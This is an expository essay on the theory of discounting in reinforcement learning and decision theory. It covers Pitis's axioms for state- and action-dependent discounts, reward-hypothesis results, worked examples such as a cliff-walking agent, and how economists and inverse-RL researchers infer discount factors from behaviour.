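Pitis's most important axiom is dynamic consistency, which requires preferences to stay the same after an action is chosen, but lets them change once chance has settled the next state. A traveller who plans to visit a museum rather than the beach must still prefer the museum after boarding her train, when she does not yet know the weather at her destination. She may prefer the beach if she then learns that it is sunny. Pitis compares the axiom with Koopmans's stationarity, which also preserves a ranking when the same first step is added before each option.

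### The discount factor as a slope

The recursion follows from comparing two utilities that an agent assigns to each continuation Π, the policy it follows after taking a fixed action a in a fixed state s. Before the agent acts, the utility is U(s, aΠ). Just after it acts, while the next state s′ is still unknown, it assigns the expected utility E[U(s′, Π)].

By dynamic consistency, both utilities rank the continuations in the same way. They also agree on lotteries over continuations, and each values a lottery at its expected utility. The expected-utility theorem allows two such functions to differ only in their zero and unit. So there are a number R(s,a) and a positive number Γ(s,a) such that, for every Π,

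U(s, aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) · E[U(s′, Π)].

For example, suppose three continuations have utilities 0, 40 and 100 just after the action. The middle one is then as good as a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the best and a 60 per cent chance of the worst. The agent must also judge them equally good before the action. If the worst and best continuations have utilities 10 and 60 before the action, the middle one has utility 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30. All three values fit the line 10 + 0.5W, where W is the utility just after the action. The intercept, 10, is the reward, and the slope, 0.5, is the discount factor.

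This derivation uses neither horizon continuity nor any assumption of impatience. It treats each state and action separately, so the slope after one action does not constrain the slope after another. Fixed discounting makes all the slopes equal, which no axiom requires. Every MDP with a fixed γ below 1 satisfies the seven axioms, but Pitis uses an agent that walks along a cliff to show that the converse is false.

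Horizon continuity limits the discounts in the long run. Pitis uses it to show that if an optimal policy exists, there is also one that depends only on the current state. He derives a stronger result for a finite number of states, if the utilities of different policies vary enough. Each policy has a list of utilities, one for each state, and these lists must span the whole space of such lists. Then, under any stationary policy, the combined weight of discounts and transition probabilities over n steps goes to zero as n grows.

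### Preferences over histories

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach a similar recursion from a different starting point. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that one can describe any goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. They treat a goal as a preference over finite histories of observations and actions, including histories that a given environment could never produce. The environment matters only later, when it determines which histories a policy can bring about.

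Their new axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, concerns the effect of adding an experience to the front of a history. Let t be a transition, meaning one observation and one action. Let A and B be probability distributions over histories, and let t·A be the distribution A with t placed in front of each history. For every t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

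- t·A with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise A.

The axiom expresses a ratio between strengths of preference without mentioning utilities. If the agent has a utility u, the indifference amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Suppose A is worth 100 and B is worth 40, and putting t in front changes these values to 60 and 30. The difference between them falls from 60 to 30, so γ(t) is 0.5. The first lottery gives a two-thirds chance of 60 and a one-third chance of 40, and the second gives a two-thirds chance of 30 and a one-third chance of 100. Both lotteries are worth about 53.3.

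The main theorem now needs only a few lines. The expected-utility conditions supply a utility u, and one can set u to 0 for the empty history. Let r(t) be the utility of t alone. Now take A to be any history h and B to be the empty history. The axiom gives

u(t·h)/(1+γ(t)) + 0 = r(t)/(1+γ(t)) + γ(t)u(h)/(1+γ(t)),

and multiplying by 1+γ(t) leaves u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). In the other direction, any utility with this form satisfies the axiom.

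The proof is short partly because the axiom almost contains the conclusion. It assumes that each transition has a fixed ratio γ(t) between 0 and 1. The paper's comparison with two earlier axioms is therefore more informative. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) proposed both for preferences over trajectories in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*.

The weaker one is memorylessness: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers t·A to t·B. Applying the slope argument again gives u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ) for every trajectory τ that can follow t, with a positive multiplier m(t). Two numbers for each transition therefore determine the utility of every trajectory. Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom is equivalent to the Memoryless axiom if γ(t) may be any number ≥ 0. Strictly, zero should be excluded, because an agent with γ(t) = 0 would be indifferent to everything after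 t, whereas memorylessness preserves every strict preference. Their proof in fact takes γ(t) to be positive.

The stronger axiom, additivity, applies within one branch of a lottery. Suppose two lotteries each have a branch that begins with the same trajectory and has the same probability, while their other branches may differ. Replacing that trajectory in both lotteries with another that ends in the same state must not change which lottery the agent prefers.

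This forces every multiplier to be 1. Start with an even chance of τ or nothing, compared with an even chance of nothing or τ. The agent is indifferent, since these are the same lottery. Now put t in front of the first branch on each side. Additivity preserves the indifference, so

½[r(t) + m(t)u(τ)] + ½ · 0 = ½r(t) + ½u(τ),

which gives m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) is not zero. An agent of this kind does not mind which of two equally likely histories t delays, even if one is much better than the other. An impatient agent would rather delay the worse one.

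Memorylessness allows a different positive multiplier for each transition, while additivity allows only a multiplier of 1, so neither axiom implies a fixed discount of 0.9. Getting that discount requires assuming Temporal γ-Indifference with γ = 0.9 for every t.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoid that assumption by treating fixed discounting as a fact about the world. They define an MDP without a discount factor, and note that one can imitate γ by raising the probability that the process ends. If a process ends after a step with probability 0.1, imitating a discount of 0.99 raises that probability to 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109. The agent in that model has no time preference, and the discount is constant only because the added risk of ending is constant.

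The older theorems on additive utility do not apply directly to sequences of transitions. They assume that the parts of an outcome can be combined freely, as Koopmans's periods can, but each transition has to start in the state where the last one ended.

### The claim behind a single constant

A fixed γ makes a claim about every state, every action and every pair of continuations:

U(s, aΠ) − U(s, aΩ) = γ · (E[U(s′, Π)] − E[U(s′, Ω)]).

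A fixed discount factor shrinks differences in preference by the same ratio at each step, whatever the agent did in that step. Suppose a courier returns to the same depot every evening, and her discount factor Γ is 0.99 on days when she takes the flat route and 0.9 when she takes the mountain route. If the difference comes from a risk of not returning, a modeller can put that risk into the transition probabilities and use one discount factor for both routes. But if she always returns, and taking the mountain route makes her care less about everything afterwards, a single discount factor cannot represent her preferences.

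Her attitude is unusual but still consistent in the sense of the axioms. Before she sets out, she ranks plans for the following days exactly as she will rank them in the evening, so she never abandons a plan merely because the time has come to carry it out. Dynamic consistency requires this, and it holds for any positive slopes.

The best argument for a constant γ is that if only delay may reduce the weight of a benefit, steps of equal length should reduce it equally. The courier breaks this rule because she discounts her two routes differently even though they take the same time. But the rule is a judgement about which considerations may count, and someone can reject it while accepting all seven axioms. Even someone who accepts it would need different discounts for the two actions if the mountain route took two days and the flat route one. In Koopmans's theory, the constant came from extended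 independence, the condition that the trade-off between the first two periods does not depend on later periods. None of Pitis's axioms makes the discount constant.

One can also test the claim, at least in principle. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds rewards and discounts from a ranking of single transitions and of transitions that occur twice in a row. If a transition t has utility 10 and t followed by t has utility 18, the second occurrence adds 8, so the discount γ(t) is 8/10, or 0.8. If the discount factor is fixed, every transition with non-zero reward will give the same ratio. The test requires the person to rank repetitions that may never occur in practice.

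### Variable discounts in task design

Computer scientists had used variable discounts before Pitis offered a justification for them. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) proposed a discount γ(s,a,s′) between 0 and 1 that depends on the state, the action and the next state. The weight of a later reward is the product of the discounts on all the transitions before it. White wanted a practical way to describe an environment once and then set different tasks in it by changing the rewards and discounts.

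A discount of 0 can mark the end of an episode. White describes a chain of three states in which moving right from the last state completes the task and returns the agent to the first. If the discount for that move is 0, nothing after it affects the value of the attempt, and the programmer needs no artificial final state.

A discount between 0 and 1 can instead make choices in one part of a task depend partly on what follows. In White's taxi example, a car collects and delivers a passenger. Most steps carry a penalty of 1, turns add a little more, and that extra penalty doubles when the passenger is aboard. With a discount of 0 at the pick-up and 0.99 elsewhere, the program minimises turns on the way to the passenger and ignores the journey afterwards. The car arrives facing the wrong way, and the total penalty for the trip is 8. With 0.1 at the pick-up, the car approaches from a better direction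 and the total falls to 7.7. In theory, a constant discount should produce the same route, but in White's experiment numerical imprecision led to a worse policy.

White compares the two routes by their undiscounted totals, so in this case the variable discount is a solver discount, and the 0.1 does not mean that the passenger's journey matters a tenth as much as the car's approach. The 0 at the end of an episode is part of the evaluation, because it defines which rewards count towards the task. Given a finite number of states and a unique long-run pattern of visits to them, her convergence proofs require only that the policy sometimes makes a transition with a discount below 1.

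Pitis presents his result as a normative justification for a slight generalisation of White's approach, but White's discount, unlike Pitis's, can depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and White's discount is 0.1 for s₁ and 0.9 for s₂. Plan Π is better than plan Ω by 10 in s₁ and worse by 5 in s₂. After acting, the agent prefers Π, which has an average advantage of 2.5. Before acting, the agent applies the discounts, so Π's average advantage becomes ½(0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5) = −1.75 and it prefers Ω. This reversal violates Pitis's sixth axiom. A modeller can remove the conflict by recording in the next state how the agent got there and applying the discount one step later.

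Memorylessness does not raise this difficulty because it applies only to comparisons between continuations from the same next state. The multipliers of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh can therefore depend on that state.

### Discount factors above 1

The slope Γ must be positive, but it can be 1 or greater. With Γ(s,a) = 1.2, a difference between two continuations counts for 20% more before the action than after it. Pitis reports that R. F. Meyer, in a 1976 chapter, and Epstein, in a 1983 paper, derived the same recursion but concluded that the discount can never exceed 1.

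The argument treats preferences as preferences over trajectories. It assumes that every trajectory has a utility, that these utilities are bounded, and that at least one trajectory τ has a nonzero utility. If Γ(s,a) = 1.2 for some s and a, then R(s,a) must be 0, because otherwise the sum of rewards for the trajectory that repeats s and a forever would grow without limit, and that trajectory would have no utility. Each time (s,a) is added to the front of τ, the utility is therefore multiplied by 1.2. If τ is worth 10, ten repetitions make it worth 62 and fifty make it worth about 91,000. Further repetitions would exceed any bound, so Γ cannot be above 1.

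Pitis replies that an agent doesn't have to rank every sequence one can write down. In Pitis's framework, the agent ranks prospects, and a trajectory matters only if some prospect can produce it. The trajectory that repeats s and a for ever may be impossible, like a chess game in which White plays the pawn move e4 on every turn. A chess player has no need to evaluate such a game.

His example is a walker who tries to stay on a high path. Each step there has a reward of 25 and Γ = 1.2, but half the time the walker slips to a lower path, where the rest of the journey is worth 80. The utility of trying to stay up satisfies

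U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80) = 73 + 0.6U,

so U = 182.5. The discount exceeds 1, but the walker continues on the high path with probability only 0.5. The utility of the next attempt therefore has an effective weight of 0.6, and the sum is finite.

A discount of 1.2 is acceptable in this example only if the walker slips more than one time in six, which keeps the weight below 1. If the walker slipped one time in ten, the weight would be 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 and the rewards would add up to infinity. The equation would still have a solution, U = −432.5, but it would no longer represent the sum.

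Pitis's example also works only if one gives up the bound on utility even for trajectories that can happen, which is a bigger concession to Meyer and Epstein than the chess comparison suggests. A walker who slips on the nth step gets a total of 205 × 1.2ⁿ − 125. For n = 10 that is about 1,144, with a probability of one in 1,024. Every one of these trajectories is possible, and their utilities have no upper limit.

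A different case supports his reply without giving up the bound. Suppose a farmer must alternate between planting, with Γ = 1.5, and harvesting, with Γ = 0.6. The discount over each full cycle is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if rewards are bounded, every possible trajectory has a bounded utility even though one of the discounts exceeds 1.

Whether the Meyer–Epstein bound is reasonable therefore depends on how far preferences should extend beyond the actual environment. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of all histories, including impossible ones, that should make sense in any environment. The farmer would then have to assign a value to repeated planting, and the discount of 1.5 would cause problems. Someone who designs an agent for one known environment has less reason to accept the bound.

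A discount above 1 causes a further problem for agents that choose partly at random. Many programs pick each action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking a in state s, and a higher β makes the best action more likely. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, studies the recursion for this rule. The recursion adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the agent spreads its choices. This bonus conflicts with the independence axiom if one treats the agent's own choices as lotteries. Pitis therefore applies the axiom only to chance events and uses separate axioms for the agent's choices.

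In his example there is one state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, and the risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. An agent that always chooses the best action plays safe for ever and gets 20. For the agent that chooses partly at random, the value V has to satisfy

V = (1/β) · log( exp[β(10 + 0.5V)] + exp[β(−25 + 2V)] ).

The choice rule gives the safe action probability x = exp[β(10 − 0.5V)] and the risky action probability y = exp[β(V − 25)]. V cancels in the product x²y, which equals exp(−5β). Because x + y = 1, this product is at most 4/27, its value at x = 2/3. A finite V therefore exists only if exp(−5β) is at most 4/27, so β must be at least about 0.382. Below that threshold, the agent chooses the risky action too often for V to be finite. At the threshold, its average discount is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.

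Pitis proves that with horizon continuity, a finite number of states and the earlier condition on the variety of utilities, the threshold disappears and the recursion has exactly one solution for every positive β. Horizon continuity removes the threshold by excluding problems like this one. An agent that takes the risky action n times and then plays safe gets 25 − 5 × 2ⁿ, which falls without limit as n grows. Horizon continuity requires such values to converge for every policy, even one that no sensible agent would follow.

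### Markov preference, hypothetical comparisons and the far future

Markov preference looks like a strong assumption because the past often matters. Someone who wants soup after pizza and pizza after soup violates it if the state does not include the previous meal. Pitis offers several defences. One could consider only choices at the very start, before there is any history. One could treat the assumption as a limit on the design of agents, since many learning programs use only the current observation. Or one could construct states for which it holds, by grouping histories that end in the same state and leave the agent with the same ranking of policies, and treating each group as a new state.

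The construction always works, but it can turn a finite number of states into uncountably many. It also weakens any claim about discounting, for a reason related to another premise.

The expected-utility axioms apply to all prospects, including those that begin in different states. An agent never has to choose between prospects with different starting states, because it can only choose what to do from the state it is in. Pitis makes sense of these comparisons with the "veil of ignorance", which he takes from John Harsanyi and John Rawls, where someone chooses without knowing which position they will occupy. He adds that an agent's designer is in a partly similar situation, because the designer can set the agent's internal state to anything but may be unsure which history each setting represents. He admits that there is no obvious way to find out anyone's preferences over abstract prospects.

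Adding a constant to the utility of every policy from one state doesn't change the agent's choices there. Changing the unit of utility in one state need not change any choices either, but it does change the discounts. The farmer's discounts of 1.5 and 0.6 become about 0.949 each if we use a suitably smaller unit for utility in the state before harvesting. We can infer only the product of the discounts, 0.9, from the farmer's choices, so the discount above 1 comes entirely from the hypothetical comparison between the two states.

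The courier's two routes, by contrast, both start and end at the depot, so changing the unit there doesn't affect either discount. Her choices can therefore show that her discounts differ, even without the veil of ignorance. Chance events also reveal something about units, because an agent that may land in either of two states has to weigh a gain in one against a loss in the other.

If the past always matters, however, each constructed state contains the whole history, so the agent never returns to the same state. A modeller can then give every discount factor the same value, as with Koopmans's outcomes when they include the whole past, although the rewards may have to grow or shrink without limit. Observations can therefore test the claim that someone's discount factor is constant only if the same state can recur or if one accepts comparisons between different states.

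A more direct objection to horizon continuity is that it rules out caring about the average reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step it works and 0 for each step it idles. If it works for n steps and then idles for ever, its average reward is 0, however large n is, but if it never stops working, its average is 1. The axiom requires the value of working for n steps to approach the value of working for ever as n grows, but here it stays at 0.

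To handle the far future, Bowling and colleagues instead count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step n onward, the agent never ranks the first policy's histories up to step n below the second's. This rule allows γ(t) = 1, and they prove that a policy with a higher average reward is eventually ranked higher. However, the rule leaves some policies incomparable. If one policy gives rewards of 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on, and another always gives zero, the undiscounted total of the first keeps alternating between 1 and −1, so neither policy is at least as good as the other under the rule. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this rule a natural view of what it means to prefer a policy, but only one choice among others.

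Without horizon continuity, the rewards and discounts in Pitis's recursion no longer determine how good a policy is. For example, an agent that ranks policies by average reward satisfies the other six axioms if every policy has a well-defined average. The first action never affects the average, so R(s,a) is 0 and Γ(s,a) is 1 everywhere, and the recursion reduces to the statement that the utility now equals the expected utility one step later. The average satisfies this equation, but so does a utility that is the same for all policies.

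## What a fixed discount factor can reproduce and what it cannot

Pitis's axioms allow an agent to discount differently after different actions, but a modeller may still try to describe such an agent with one fixed γ and freely chosen rewards. How many of the agent's preferences this model reproduces depends on whether the modeller may also change the states or the transition probabilities.

### Three paths along a cliff

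Pitis imagines an agent that walks along the side of a cliff for ever. There is a high path, a middle path and a low path. At each step the agent stays on its path or drops to the next one down, and it can never climb back. Staying for ever is worth 50 on the high path, 0 on the middle path and 100 on the low path. One set of rewards and discounts that gives these utilities is:

| Action | Reward R | Discount Γ |
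|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |
| Drop from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| Drop from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 |

The utility of any plan is the first reward plus Γ times the utility of what follows. Staying low forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. An agent in the middle that drops at once gets −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80, and an agent at the top that drops twice in a row gets −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70. These are the best plans from each path. If the agent first waits for one step, the utility falls from 80 to 0.875 × 80 = 70 in the middle, and from 70 to 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 at the top. Longer waits bring the utility closer to that of never dropping, as horizon continuity requires. At the top, waiting one, two or three steps gives 60, 55 or 52.5, and the utility of never dropping is 50.

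Suppose the modeller keeps the three states but fixes γ at 0.9. The best plans and the plans with one step of waiting must keep their utilities, which determines every reward. For staying high, 60 = R + 0.9 × 70, so R = −3. For staying in the middle, 70 = R + 0.9 × 80, so R = −2. Staying for ever is then worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30 on the high path and −20 on the middle path, so both values are wrong and their order is reversed.

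No other γ does better. The two rewards are 60 − 70γ for staying high and 70 − 80γ for staying in the middle, so

R(middle) − R(high) = 10 − 10γ,

which is positive for every γ below 1. Dividing by 1 − γ shows that the model always values the middle path at exactly 10 more than the high path, although the agent values it at 50 less.

| γ | Reward for staying high | Reward for staying in the middle | High for ever | Middle for ever |
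|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.875 | −1.25 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −3 | −2 | −30 | −20 |
| True utility | | | 50 | 0 |

The model values the high path correctly with γ = 0.5, because 0.5 is the discount for staying there, and the middle path correctly with γ = 0.875, but no single γ is right for both.

The model with γ = 0.9 also reverses a preference between two plans that begin on the same path, so the agent can choose between them. An agent on the high path can stay there for ever, or drop to the middle path and stay there for ever. The true utility is 50 for staying high and −2 + 0.9 × 0 = −2 for dropping, but the model gives −30 for staying high and −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20 for dropping.

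### Rewards built around the best plan

The rewards of −3 and −2 come from a general recipe. Let U*(s,a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterwards, and U*(s′) the utility of the best policy from the next state. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis sets

R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γE[U*(s′)]

and calls the result the optimizing MDP. Moving the last term to the other side gives U*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[U*(s′)], which is the Bellman equation. The best action in each state is still the one with the highest U*(s,a), so the agent's best policy is also the best policy in the MDP and has the same value.

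A fixed discount factor can therefore reproduce the best behaviour of any agent that satisfies the seven axioms and has an optimal policy. Even γ = 0 works if the reward for each action is set to U*(s,a), which is 70 for dropping from the high path and 60 for staying. A program that maximises only the immediate reward will then drop to the low path, because the modeller has already included the value of later steps in the rewards.

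The main drawback of the recipe is that the modeller has to know U* to write down the rewards, and anyone who knows U* has already solved the agent's problem. The recipe shows that a suitable reward exists but does not help anyone find it.

The other drawback concerns plans that are not optimal. Pitis proves a theorem that relates their value in the MDP to their true utility. For a policy that repeats one action in one state for ever, it reduces to

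U* − U = (V* − V) · (1 − γ)/(1 − Γ),

where U and V are the policy's true utility and its value in the MDP, and U* and V* are the same quantities for the best policy. With γ = 0.9, staying high loses 70 − (−30) = 100 in the MDP, and so does staying in the middle, which loses 80 − (−20). But the multiplier is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 on the high path and 0.1/0.125 = 0.8 on the middle path, so the true losses are 20 and 80.

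With several states, the gaps between Γ and γ along the policy's future course determine the error. If Γ is never above γ, the MDP can only undervalue a policy. Pitis wanted to guarantee this in general but could not, because Γ may exceed 1. A plan with a smaller loss in the MDP can have a larger true loss, although the theorem gives some support to the hope that an agent will do better as it approaches the optimum in the MDP. For example, from the high path, dropping to the middle and staying there has a loss of 90 in the MDP and a true loss of 72, while staying high has a loss of 100 in the MDP and a true loss of 20.

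These errors do no harm if an agent always finds the best plan. But if a rockfall blocks the way from the middle path to the low one, the agent should stay high, which is worth 50, rather than drop at once, which is worth −2. In the MDP with the rewards for γ = 0.9, dropping at once is worth −20 and staying high is worth −30, so an agent that optimises it perfectly will choose the worst plan available.

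The modeller can repair this fault by setting the reward for staying high to 5 and the reward for staying in the middle to 0. With γ = 0.9 and the other rewards unchanged, this produces the right path both before and after the rockfall. But the new rewards misrank other plans. Before the rockfall, an agent that starts at the top and waits for one step on the way down gets 60 if it waits on the high path and 61 if it waits on the middle path. The repaired model gives 68 and 62.8, so it wrongly ranks waiting on the high path first.

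The original table of R and Γ needs no changes after the rockfall. Pitis quotes Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's claim that rewards are "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of a task". Rewards from the optimizing MDP do not fit that description, because they depend on which plan was best in one environment.

Pitis thinks the misranking could be serious even in a stable environment, because people, the only general-purpose agents we know of, often fail to find the best plan. One remedy is to give the agent both R and Γ. Another is to let it choose a goal first and then use a separate MDP with fixed γ to reach it. On the cliff, the agent would choose a path by its true utility and use the MDP only to get there. The second remedy works if people can compare goals more accurately than they compare detailed plans, which Pitis thinks likely but does not test.

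### Moving the discount into the history or the world

If the reward may depend on the whole past, a modeller can absorb any discounting into it. Let h be the history so far, t the next transition and u the agent's utility function over histories. Bowling and colleagues define the reward as

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

the change in utility when t is added to the end of h. Over n transitions these rewards add up to

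[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀).

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus a constant. The expected-utility axioms are enough for this, and the sum contains no discount factor. On the high path the rewards are 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, which total 50. A modeller who wants to use γ = 0.9 can divide the reward k steps from now by 0.9ᵏ, which gives 25, 13.9, 7.7 and so on.

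Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the past, so an agent with limited computing power may be unable to calculate it. The agent on the cliff only has to remember the product of its past discounts and multiply each ordinary reward by it. But this product can take infinitely many values, so a model with three states becomes one with infinitely many. With γ = 0.5, the low path also requires rewards of 10, 18, 32.4 and so on, each 1.8 times the one before, and the definition of an MDP excludes unbounded rewards.

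The modeller can instead keep the rewards and change the transition probabilities, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do to imitate a fixed γ. If Γ(s,a) is no greater than γ, let the process end after that action with probability 1 − Γ/γ, and give the end a value of 0. Then

R + γ[(Γ/γ) · E U(s′) + (1 − Γ/γ) · 0] = R + Γ · E U(s′).

On the cliff with γ = 0.9, the walk must have about a 44 per cent chance of ending after each step of staying high and about a 3 per cent chance after each step of staying in the middle. The other actions never end it. This model reproduces the true utility of every plan, including the 50 and the 0. It is consistent with the earlier impossibility result because it has a fourth state and different transition probabilities. This method cannot produce a discount above γ, because the process would have to continue with a probability greater than 1.

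This model also includes fatal accidents that nobody expects. In the model, a rope that prevented them would have positive value on the high path, although there is actually nothing for it to prevent. If the path really is dangerous, the modeller has to represent falls separately, because a real fall may be far worse than 0.

γ can stand for a continuation probability. If an agent does not discount, but the process continues after each step with probability γ, the reward t steps from now arrives with probability γᵗ, which is its weight in the discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, the process lasts 100 steps on average, and the chance that it lasts more than 69 is about one half.

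An impatient agent with γ = 0.9 that always survives ranks policies exactly as a patient agent would if it survived each step with probability 0.9. This holds only if the chance of ending is constant and known, because under uncertainty about that chance, the weights on future rewards no longer fall by the same factor each step.

### Discounts that a change of units cannot remove

A change of units gave the farmer who alternated between planting and harvesting the same discount for both actions. The cliff agent's discounts do not allow this. To see why, suppose each action leads to one certain next state, and multiply the utility of every plan from state s by a positive number k(s). The recursion becomes

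k(s)U(s, aΠ) = k(s)R(s,a) + [Γ(s,a) · k(s)/k(s′)] · k(s′)U(s′, Π).

The new discount is therefore Γ(s,a) · k(s)/k(s′), so a modeller can raise or lower the discount on any single transition between two different states by changing the units. The product of the discounts around a cycle, such as from planting to harvesting and back, is the same in any units, because each k(s) appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and cancels.

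If each state is reachable from every other, some choice of units gives a common γ exactly when the product of the discounts around every cycle of n steps is γⁿ. The farmer example meets this condition, with γ² = 0.9. On the cliff, staying on a path is a cycle of one step, so k(s)/k(s′) is 1 and changing units cannot alter the discounts of 0.5, 0.875 and 0.9. The three paths therefore have no common γ, even if one refuses to compare utilities across paths. The discounts for dropping could be any positive numbers, because the agent never returns to the path it has left.

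In principle, one can measure the discounts on the cycles by offering the agent lotteries. Let D be the plan of dropping at once and S the plan of staying for ever. Waiting for one step and then following D is worth R + ΓU(D), and U(S) is R + ΓU(S). Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

U(wait, then D) = Γ · U(D) + (1 − Γ) · U(S).

So the agent should be indifferent between waiting for one step and a lottery that gives D with probability Γ and S otherwise. Γ is 50 per cent on the high path, since 60 = 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50, and 87.5 per cent on the middle path, since 70 = 0.875 × 80 + 0.125 × 0. With a fixed discount factor, Γ would be the same on both paths.

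### Inferring a discount factor from behaviour

Observers usually see how an agent acts when no such lotteries are offered. The cliff agent walks down to the low path, which is consistent with every γ if the observer is free to choose the rewards.

Even an observer who knows the rewards can usually infer only a range for γ from a policy. An agent that enters loop B in the two-loop problem must have a γ of at least 0.5, but it could be 0.6 or 0.99. *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi) builds on a 1966 theorem by Richard Smallwood, which states that the possible values of γ divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. At the border between two intervals, the best action changes in just one state. The paper's algorithm therefore finds the range for an observed policy by comparing it with every policy that differs from it in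 one state, and solving a polynomial equation for the values of γ at which the two are equally good.

In one example with four states and two actions, the best policy changes when the discount factor γ is about 0.38 and again at about 0.91, so an observer who sees the policy that is best between those values learns only that γ lies between them. The uncertainty grows if the agent may make small mistakes, because the policy that is optimal above 0.91 comes within 10 per cent of the best value for any γ from 0.09 upwards.

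A changing environment helps narrow the possible values of γ, because each new policy gives another range and γ must lie in all of them. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated agents with a γ of 0.9 in four processes with 10 to 100 states, and changed the rewards and transition probabilities over 20 stages. The final ranges contained 0.9 to within rounding, and the widest ran from 0.87 to 0.91. In these simulations, however, the agent was given a fixed γ and learned the best policy at every stage, and the observer saw that policy in full and knew all the rewards. An agent with the cliff walker's discounts could produce ranges that do not overlap, which would show that the observer had the wrong rewards or was wrong to assume a fixed γ.

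Economists who study real choices seldom know the rewards. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) examines a standard model in which a person chooses repeatedly among a few options. Each option's utility has a part that depends on the state and a random part that the researcher cannot see but whose distribution is known. The researcher can therefore infer differences in value between the options from how often the person chooses each one. For instance, if someone chooses to work three times as often as not, the difference is log 3.

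Researchers cannot infer γ from these frequencies. For any γ from 0 up to 1, they can fit the data perfectly by subtracting γ times the expected value of what follows from the value of each option and calling the remainder current utility. The subtraction is the same as in the optimizing MDP, but here it reproduces all the choice probabilities as well as the best action. Abbring and Daljord trace this result to John Rust's work in 1994 and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's in 2002. Researchers usually respond by assuming a plausible γ, such as 0.95.

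Learning more requires something that changes the future without changing current utility. Abbring and Daljord describe an American insurance scheme for prescription drugs. Patients paid 25 per cent of their costs while their yearly total was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. Patients who ignored the future would cut back only after passing $2,510, whereas those who looked ahead would start cutting back as they approached it late in the year. If a drug gives the same immediate benefit at both levels of spending, any difference in purchases must come from concern about later costs. Petrol loyalty schemes offer similar evidence, because customers buy more often as they get closer to a reward.

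Abbring and Daljord prove that such evidence generally gives a set of separate values for γ, not the single value researchers had often assumed. Only finitely many of these values lie outside any given neighbourhood of 1. In one of their examples, with three states and two choices, γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 fit the same data equally well. A person may respond only a little to the future because they give little weight to large differences in it or a lot of weight to small ones. The size of those differences also depends on γ, so the equation for γ is nonlinear and can have several solutions.

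In some problems the equation for γ has a unique solution. Rust's 1987 study examined how Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, decided when to replace their engines. A new engine resets the mileage to zero, so what happens after a replacement does not depend on the old mileage, and the equation becomes linear. But one still has to find two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run, and Abbring and Daljord doubt that this is plausible. By contrast, a firm that can enter and leave a market for free will maximise its profit in each period, so its choices contain no information about its discount factor.

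The assumption about current utility can be wrong. Sometimes no γ fits the data, which shows that the assumption has failed, but a false assumption can also fit perfectly and give a false γ. The alternative is to assume a formula for payoffs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) contrasts Abbring and Daljord's result with a 2018 study that assumes such a formula and generally finds a single γ. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) allows an additional discount on everything after the present, so it has two unknowns and needs two equations of this kind.

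Computer scientists have concentrated on the reverse problem of finding the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents whose choices are partly random. They show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. Using different environments is more practical, because it is hard to observe the same person with two discount factors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, extend the analysis to agents without a fixed γ and study what their behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward. They consider the earlier restriction to fixed discounting a serious limitation, because people seem not to discount that way.

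An estimate of γ from behaviour therefore always depends on an assumption about rewards. Two researchers can explain the same observed choices with different levels of patience if they make different assumptions about what the person enjoys now.

### Policies that no Markov reward singles out

A fixed γ cannot reproduce some preferences, for reasons unrelated to discounting. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who wants a Markov reward that will lead a learning agent to one of a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the set if, from the starting state, all acceptable policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower one.

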